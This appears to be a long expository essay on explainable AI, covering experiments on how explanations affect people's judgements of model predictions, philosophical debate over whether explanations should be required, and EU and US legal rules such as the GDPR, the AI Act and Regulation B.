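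One can prove that an explanation of a model's prediction can help people predict the model's outputs. But once people have seen the prediction, the explanation cannot help them find the correct answer or detect a mistake unless they also know something about the subject. For example, if a model classifies an article as sport and highlights the word "basketball", an alien who cannot read any human language can learn that the model associates this string of symbols with sport, but cannot judge whether the association is correct.

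A refused applicant is usually better placed than the alien to spot a mistake. The bank cannot tell from its formula alone that its data are wrong, but the applicant may know that both payments recorded as late arrived on time. So explanations can help people correct a decision by prompting them to supply facts the bank does not have.

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 242 people judged whether someone earned more than $50,000. Participants saw the person's age and education, an invented model's prediction, and which of the two inputs had supposedly mattered more. For 106 participants, the researchers replaced the labels "age" and "education" with "feature A" and "feature B" so that they could not use what they knew about incomes. This group agreed with the model 71% of the time, compared with 54% for the others.

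The experiment measured agreement rather than accuracy, so the gap does not show that the first group relied on the model too much. Half of the predictions, such as a low income for someone with a master's degree, also went against what most people expect, so people who could read the labels had an obvious reason to reject them.

A second, more informative comparison covered 70 people who expected income to rise with age and education and thought education mattered more. When a prediction matched their expectations, they agreed with it 91% of the time if the explanation highlighted education and 84% of the time if it highlighted age. An explanation highlighting age might, for example, attribute a 25-year-old's predicted high income to their age, which makes little sense. Only the explanation had changed, so people were using it to judge the prediction, though the effect was small. As the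 researchers say, the experiment does not directly test their theorems.

### Explanations and better decisions

Later work also suggests that explanations help when they add something to what people know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments. All three kinds of explanation reliably made people more accurate at detecting deceptive writing. Explanations made little difference when people judged whether a text was positive or negative, because the explanations contained little useful information that people lacked. Perfect use of the available information could have improved accuracy by roughly 10% in one experiment and 15% in the other.

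Chen and colleagues give an example of how an explanation could teach people about deception. In one set of hotel reviews, a model treated the word "Chicago" as a sign that a review was fake. People had been paid to invent reviews of Chicago hotels, and people who invent a review tend to leave out more specific details, such as the street or neighbourhood. Someone who worked this out could apply it to other reviews.

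The kind of explanation matters too, but *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports that earlier comparisons produced contrasting results. In a study on predicting reoffending, people with some knowledge of the subject benefited most from seeing how much each input had contributed to the prediction. In a stock-trading task, people were more likely to follow a confident but mistaken AI system when the explanation gave similar examples than when it gave rules or important inputs.

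In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23), and including explanations made no significant difference. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, so most involved much weaker systems than today's. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) proposes paying more attention to what people learn. Someone who sees only a prediction and an explanation may be unable to tell good explanations from bad ones, but could learn to if also told whether each prediction was right.

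People can also learn by changing the inputs. Pafla and colleagues imagine a clinic deciding whether to send a patient with chest pain for an urgent heart examination. One system gives 1 point for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for raised troponin (a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle) and 0.5 for being over 65. It subtracts 1 if the pain has a clear cause other than the heart, and recommends the examination at 2 points or more. A patient over 65 with an abnormal trace has 1.5 points. If a blood test then shows raised troponin, the score rises to 2.5, and the staff can see why the recommendation has changed.

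The other system is a chatbot that recommends the examination and gives plausible reasons. When a doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin result were different, it answers that this depends on the overall picture. Pafla and colleagues argue that a system is explainable to its users only if they can test it with questions like this and correct it.

The clinic is imaginary, so the example does not show that staff would make better decisions with the scoring system. The chatbot's answer might also be accurate, since its recommendation could depend on many facts at once. The staff can check this by changing only the troponin result and asking again several times. With the scoring system, they could have seen the effect of that result in advance for every patient.

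## Whether explanations of AI decisions should be required

A clinic's staff might choose the scoring system over the chatbot because they can check it, but whether they should be required to is a separate question. Requiring explanations could deny patients a more accurate system, but without a requirement, people may be unable to challenge decisions about their health, work or money. Philosophers disagree about which is worse, while lawmakers have already imposed several duties to explain.

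### A duty that depends on the decision

Many companies and campaign groups have adopted principles that require AI systems to be explainable. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that these principles put the requirement in the wrong place.

1. People owe an explanation for an action that harms someone or could do so. A child who hits her brother has to say why, but a child who suddenly starts dancing does not.
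2. The duty to explain therefore depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it.
3. Many AI systems make decisions that carry little risk.
4. So a requirement covering every AI system would rule out useful ones for no good reason.

One example is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognised them with 93% accuracy, compared with 73% for human operators, and did so about 30 seconds sooner. Robbins argues that the software cannot do harm, because a patient whose cardiac arrest it misses is no worse off than without it. But a footnote raises the worry that operators might assume nothing is wrong whenever the software is silent. Whether a system is low-risk depends on how people use it, so someone has to find that out before classifying it as low-risk.

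Most defenders of explanation could accept this argument, since they have decisions such as refused loans in mind. For those decisions, Robbins also argues that an explanation helps a bank check its model only if the bank already knows which considerations are acceptable. But a bank that knows this could write the rules itself and would not need machine learning. Robbins concludes that machine learning should not make decisions that need explaining.

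Buijsman (2023) replies in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* that people can often judge a decision without being able to write rules for making it. Most of us can tell a good driver from a bad one, but nobody could write down everything a good driver does. The loan formula worked out by hand shows another gap in the argument. A bank may know that income and late payments are acceptable grounds without knowing how much income should make up for one late payment. In that formula, the figure of 16,000 came from training, and anyone can check the resulting decisions.

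### Accuracy before explanation

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that doctors should judge AI systems by their tested accuracy. As Buijsman recounts, London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and that nobody is certain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also harmed patients with treatments based on mistaken theories. London argues that doctors often know too little about causes to justify a treatment or diagnosis that way, but can justify it through careful tests. If explainable systems are less accurate, requiring them will lead to more missed diagnoses.

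Buijsman answers that aspirin is a treatment, not a decision. A doctor who doesn't know how aspirin works can still say that she prescribed it because the patient was in pain and it had helped similar patients, and her colleagues can judge whether this was a good reason. London's examples show that a doctor can explain a decision well without knowing how the treatment works, but not that a decision needs no explanation.

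Accuracy tests can also miss a danger that an explanation would reveal. In a well-known case, a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was accurate on past records because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ratings to decide whom to send home would have put these patients at great risk. London would let hospitals use a system only for the exact task on which researchers had tested it. Following that rule would prevent the mistake, but someone would have to notice that predicting deaths under normal care and deciding who needs care are different tasks.

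Another reply accepts that results are what matter. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, points out that a system can be more accurate than the people who use it. In one experiment, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive and then saw the answer of an AI system that was right 86% of the time. They scored 53.9%, compared with 55.5% for people without the system, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. In another, 181 recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those given a system with 85% accuracy did worse than those given one with 75%, apparently because they made less effort.

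These results count against judging a system by its accuracy alone, but they are weaker evidence for requiring explanations. Buijsman acknowledges that the usual methods of explaining outputs have made little or no difference to people's performance, although a few explanations designed for a particular task have stopped people from relying too much on the system. A hospital could test doctors and the system together, and use explanations only where they improve the results.

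*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* argues, more practically, that designers have a reason to build interpretable systems because clinicians may prefer them to more accurate ones they cannot interpret. A highly accurate system does nothing for patients if their doctors ignore it. But this is a reason for designers to offer explanations, and it would disappear if doctors came to trust opaque systems.

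### Other means to the same ends

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, asks what people want explanations for, and argues that they have mistaken one possible solution for the problem itself. Buijsman describes how the argument treats three aims:

- Having good reason to believe an output. On one respected theory of knowledge, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, whether or not the believer understands the process.
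- Preventing discrimination. Auditors can compare the results for different groups and look for biases in the training data.
- Settling disagreements between a person and a system. It may be enough to know what information each of them relied on.

Requiring explanations is unnecessary if other means serve every aim equally well. Buijsman objects that these means work better for a system as a whole than for individual decisions. When a doctor and a system reach different conclusions from the same scan, knowing that both used the scan does not settle which is right. When two people disagree like this, they ask each other for their reasons.

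The same difficulty affects applicants. An audit could show that a bank's model is accurate and treats every group fairly, but the bank might still have the wrong data about one applicant. Krishnan could answer that the bank should let applicants see their data, which requires no explanation. That would help, but suppose the applicant with an income of 30,000 sees two late payments wrongly listed on her file. If she gets only one corrected, her probability of approval rises from 25% to 43% and the bank still refuses her. She has to know how the model counts late payments to know that she must dispute both.

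Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, would replace explanation with justification. They compare this to the work of an appeal court, which checks whether a trial judge made legal errors and gave sound reasons, rather than trying to discover the judge's true motives. They argue that people should similarly ask whether a system for allocating donated organs distributes them in an ethically acceptable way. They also argue that people can trust a system that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it.

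To show that understanding does not guarantee trust, Babic and colleagues imagine a simple and otherwise fair system that reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone who learned of this rule would trust the system less, but they could object to the rule only because they had learned of it. Judging whether a decision is justified usually requires at least some explanation of how it was made, just as an appeal court needs to read the trial judge's reasons.

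### Planning and contesting

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a requirement on behalf of the people whom decisions affect.

1. People have a right to something if they need it to protect an important interest that is under threat, and if the cost to others is tolerable.
2. People have an important interest in being able to put their case, plan around the rules and get mistakes corrected. Vredenburgh calls this informed self-advocacy.
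3. The interest is especially important in institutions that have power over people and that people cannot easily avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and many employers.
4. Opaque rules threaten this interest, whether a computer or a bureaucracy applies them.
5. Explanations are necessary to protect it, and their cost is tolerable.
6. So people have a right to explanations from such institutions.

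One objection to step 5 is that evidence of a mistake would be enough. Vredenburgh replies with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs he was qualified for. All required a personality test, and no employer hired him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants would not know what to make of a red score unless someone told them what the test was for and why the employer thought it relevant.

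Vredenburgh thinks institutions should state their main rules and the reasons for them, and describe what generally leads to the outcome the institution wants, such as the repayment of a loan. This requires less detail than a full account of a model's calculations. Vredenburgh's example is an Australian programme that looked for people who had claimed too much in benefits. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The programme would assign them an income of 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, and so wrongly record them as earning while claiming. Anyone who knew the method could spot the error without a record of how the programme had processed their case.

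The difficulty and expense of providing explanations are the most disputed part of the argument. Vredenburgh accepts that a detailed explanation may be useless to non-experts, that a simple one may leave out too much, and that writing a separate explanation for each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes stating the rules in general terms and providing experts free of charge, like the caseworkers who help people claim benefits. The right to explanation would prohibit using a complex system that could seriously harm someone who has no way of learning how to comply with its rules.

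Cordasco and Véliz reply in the Journal of Business Ethics that the interest in self-advocacy cannot support a general right to explanation. Explanations serve this interest only if they are reliable and can be checked independently. These requirements conflict with accuracy when people have to discover their criteria as they decide. A theatre director at an audition, for instance, may not know what she wants until she hears it. If she had to give every rejected actor reasons that others could verify, she might start choosing actors by their qualifications. Cordasco and Véliz accept that people are sometimes owed a full explanation, but on grounds of legality, fairness or trust.

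This is a good objection to a right to an explanation of every important decision. It has less force against explaining refused loans, because lenders know in advance that they want borrowers who will repay. They find it hard to predict who will, but they can state which facts led to a prediction even if nobody knows why those facts predict repayment.

Taylor objects that the explanations people want may be difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. The objection does not apply to simple models, but for complex ones it extends to Vredenburgh's general rules, because a simplified rule may be wrong about a particular applicant. An institution could reduce this risk by testing each explanation before sending it.

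Buijsman suggests a compromise in which people must be able to explain the final decision, but not necessarily every system that helped them make it. For example, a bank might use an opaque network to find applications with missing documents and have a loan officer make and explain the decisions. This works only if the reasons the officer gives are her real reasons for the decision. If she follows a network's rating and then looks for reasons to support it, she gives the applicant a rationalisation, and experiments on choice suggest that she might not notice the difference.

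### The charge of a double standard

It can seem unfair to demand more of machines than of people, since a loan officer's reasons may be no more reliable than a machine's. According to TechCentral.ie's *Google's research chief questions value of explainable AI* (2017), Norvig made this point at an event in Sydney. He said that people decide first and produce an explanation when someone asks, "and that may not be the true explanation". He suggested that AI might end up in the same position, with one system trained to give answers and another to explain them.

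Norvig preferred to look for bias in a system's outputs. If a lender tells an applicant that he had too little collateral, this may be true, or the real reason may be the colour of his skin. The applicant cannot tell from the explanation, but a pattern across many decisions could reveal bias. Norvig also suggested changing an input slightly to see whether the output changes. This is an alternative to asking for an explanation, but it is also a way to find one, because it shows whether a given fact made a difference.

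Peng (2017), in *The Machines Learn But We Don't*, replied that if a second, more understandable model can account for the first one's outputs, people should consider using it instead. This suggestion is reasonable if the second model works for every case, but many such surrogate models are accurate only near the case they explain and could not replace the original. Peng also replied that society has ways to hold people accountable for their decisions but no general agreement on how to do this for machines. The blame might belong to the company that sold the system, the developers who wrote the code or the data scientists who built the model.

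Accountability distinguishes people from machines, but it does not by itself require explanations. A law could make a lender responsible for whatever its model does, and a court could order compensation without knowing how the model worked. Explanations become necessary when someone has to find out who made a mistake or prevent it from happening again.

In a 2019 paper, John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan argued that machines should not have to meet a higher standard of transparency than people. Zerilli later used the same idea to defend explaining machines by their goals and reasons. *Explanation and agency* (2022) defends a related "symmetry thesis", that automated decisions give no special reason for a right to explanation. On this view, people have a general right to an explanation of choices, including automated ones, that significantly affect them and that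 they do not understand.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh disagree, arguing that some situations do call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. They consider automated transport, among other areas, and a case that Buijsman mentions shows why the standards might differ there. Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, which made cars slow down on the motorway. Saying that the car believed there was a traffic light explains the braking, and people accept that kind of explanation from a human driver. But engineers also need to know what in the image led to the error, so that they can find other objects that would have the same effect. Every car with the software may make the same mistake, whereas one driver's odd habit affects only the people nearby.

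Zerilli and colleagues could accept this, since engineers and passengers need different explanations. Explanations of AI decisions could be held to a higher standard than explanations of human decisions when they are for the people who build and test the system, and to the same standard when they are for the people affected.

The argument from aims, that people seek understanding while machines are built only to predict accurately, doesn't justify holding AI decisions to a higher standard of explanation. A loan officer who cares only about meeting a target owes an applicant as much explanation as one who is fascinated by why people default. If a bank somehow built a model that aimed at understanding, its applicants would still need to know why it had refused them. Better reasons for a different standard are that one model can make millions of decisions, that its mistakes may be unlike those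 people expect, and that a bank can rerun it to test an explanation, which makes a higher standard easier to meet.

### European data protection law

Lawmakers have mostly avoided the question of whether machines understand. When they require an explanation, they could mean the mechanism by which a system turned data into a result, the facts that led to that result, or a justification of the decision.

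The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When a firm relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still give their point of view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

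Scholars long disagreed about whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) created a right to explanation. The Regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in a recital, a non-binding part of the preamble. The Court of Justice of the EU resolved much of the dispute on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer not creditworthy enough. The customer asked the agency how it had reached this result. The agency claimed that a trade secret protected the details, and what it did disclose suggested that the customer's credit was good. An Austrian court found that the agency had not explained enough. When the customer tried to enforce that ruling, a court in Vienna asked the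 Court of Justice what information the agency had to provide.

The Court held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. The agency had to describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. If a firm claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the firm's interests against the customer's.

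In the earlier example of the refused loan, the bank could follow the Court's suggestion by telling the applicant that it would have approved the loan if she had made no late payments, or if her income had been above 52,000. This explanation would show her how the model treated her data and help her decide what to contest, but it would not justify counting late payments in the first place. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) also connects rights to explanation with people's ability to contest decisions made by courts that use AI.

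Article 22 covers only decisions that are solely automated, but it can apply even when a person signs the final decision. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make clear that a firm may rely on the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the decision.

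### The AI Act

Douglas (2025) notes in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe’s GDPR* that automated systems can replace or support human decision-makers. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers both uses. It applies when an organisation makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. A person who believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision". The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

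A bank could not satisfy Article 86 just by describing its model in general terms, because the applicant is also entitled to an explanation of the main elements of the decision about her. These presumably include the facts that counted most against her, but the article does not expressly require the bank to justify counting them.

Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems in areas such as credit and employment until December 2027 at the latest. It did not propose postponing Article 86, but that article relies on the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so its practical effect depends on when those rules apply.

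### US credit law

Since the 1970s, lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days to tell an applicant about a refusal. The lender must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough.

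The official commentary on Regulation B describes ways of finding the principal reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. One is to identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants. For the refused applicant in the loan example, this method gives the same figures as SHAP, so late payments are the main reason and income comes second.

The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In one example from the commentary, a lender must cite the age of a car even though the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. A lender could therefore satisfy the rule with a letter that lists "late payments" and "income", without telling the applicant that an income above 52,000 would have been enough. The applicant would learn less about how to get a loan than the European customer would from the explanation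 the Court of Justice suggested.

In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation B, advised lenders that they could not lawfully use a model, however complex, if it left them unable to state the specific reasons for refusing credit. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, so it would remain even if the agency withdrew its guidance.

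Vredenburgh describes how American employment law can require employers to justify a hiring procedure because of statistical patterns, instead of requiring an explanation for every rejected applicant. Under guidance from 1979, a procedure raises concern if it selects members of one group at less than 80% of the highest group's rate. If an employer hires 50% of the men who apply and 35% of the women, the ratio is 70%, and the employer may have to justify the procedure.

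### Whether these rules assume a decider who understands

The rules on individual decisions differ in what they require.

| Rule | Mechanism | Reasons | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Yes, in intelligible terms | Yes, as far as needed to explain the result | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | No | Not directly, but the person can contest the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role | The main elements of the decision | Not expressly |
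| US credit rules | No | Yes, the principal ones | No |

A lending decision can be explained without the model, or even the bank, understanding why people default. In Europe, the Court of Justice suggested describing how different data would have changed the result, and a bank can find this out by running its model again. American lenders can likewise calculate the principal reasons from a scoring formula. *An Uninterpretable Right* argues that the European rights to explanation are misleadingly reassuring, because legal reasoning and machine reasoning do not match. This is a fair warning to anyone who expects a model to reason like a judge, but neither of these methods requires it to.

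Article 22 is the main exception, because it lets people ask for a human to intervene. The Regulation does not say how much this person must understand, but someone who only repeats the model's score gives the applicant no real chance to contest it. If the applicant says that both late payments were recorded in error, or that she was in hospital when they were due, the reviewer has to understand enough about lending to judge whether that should change the decision.
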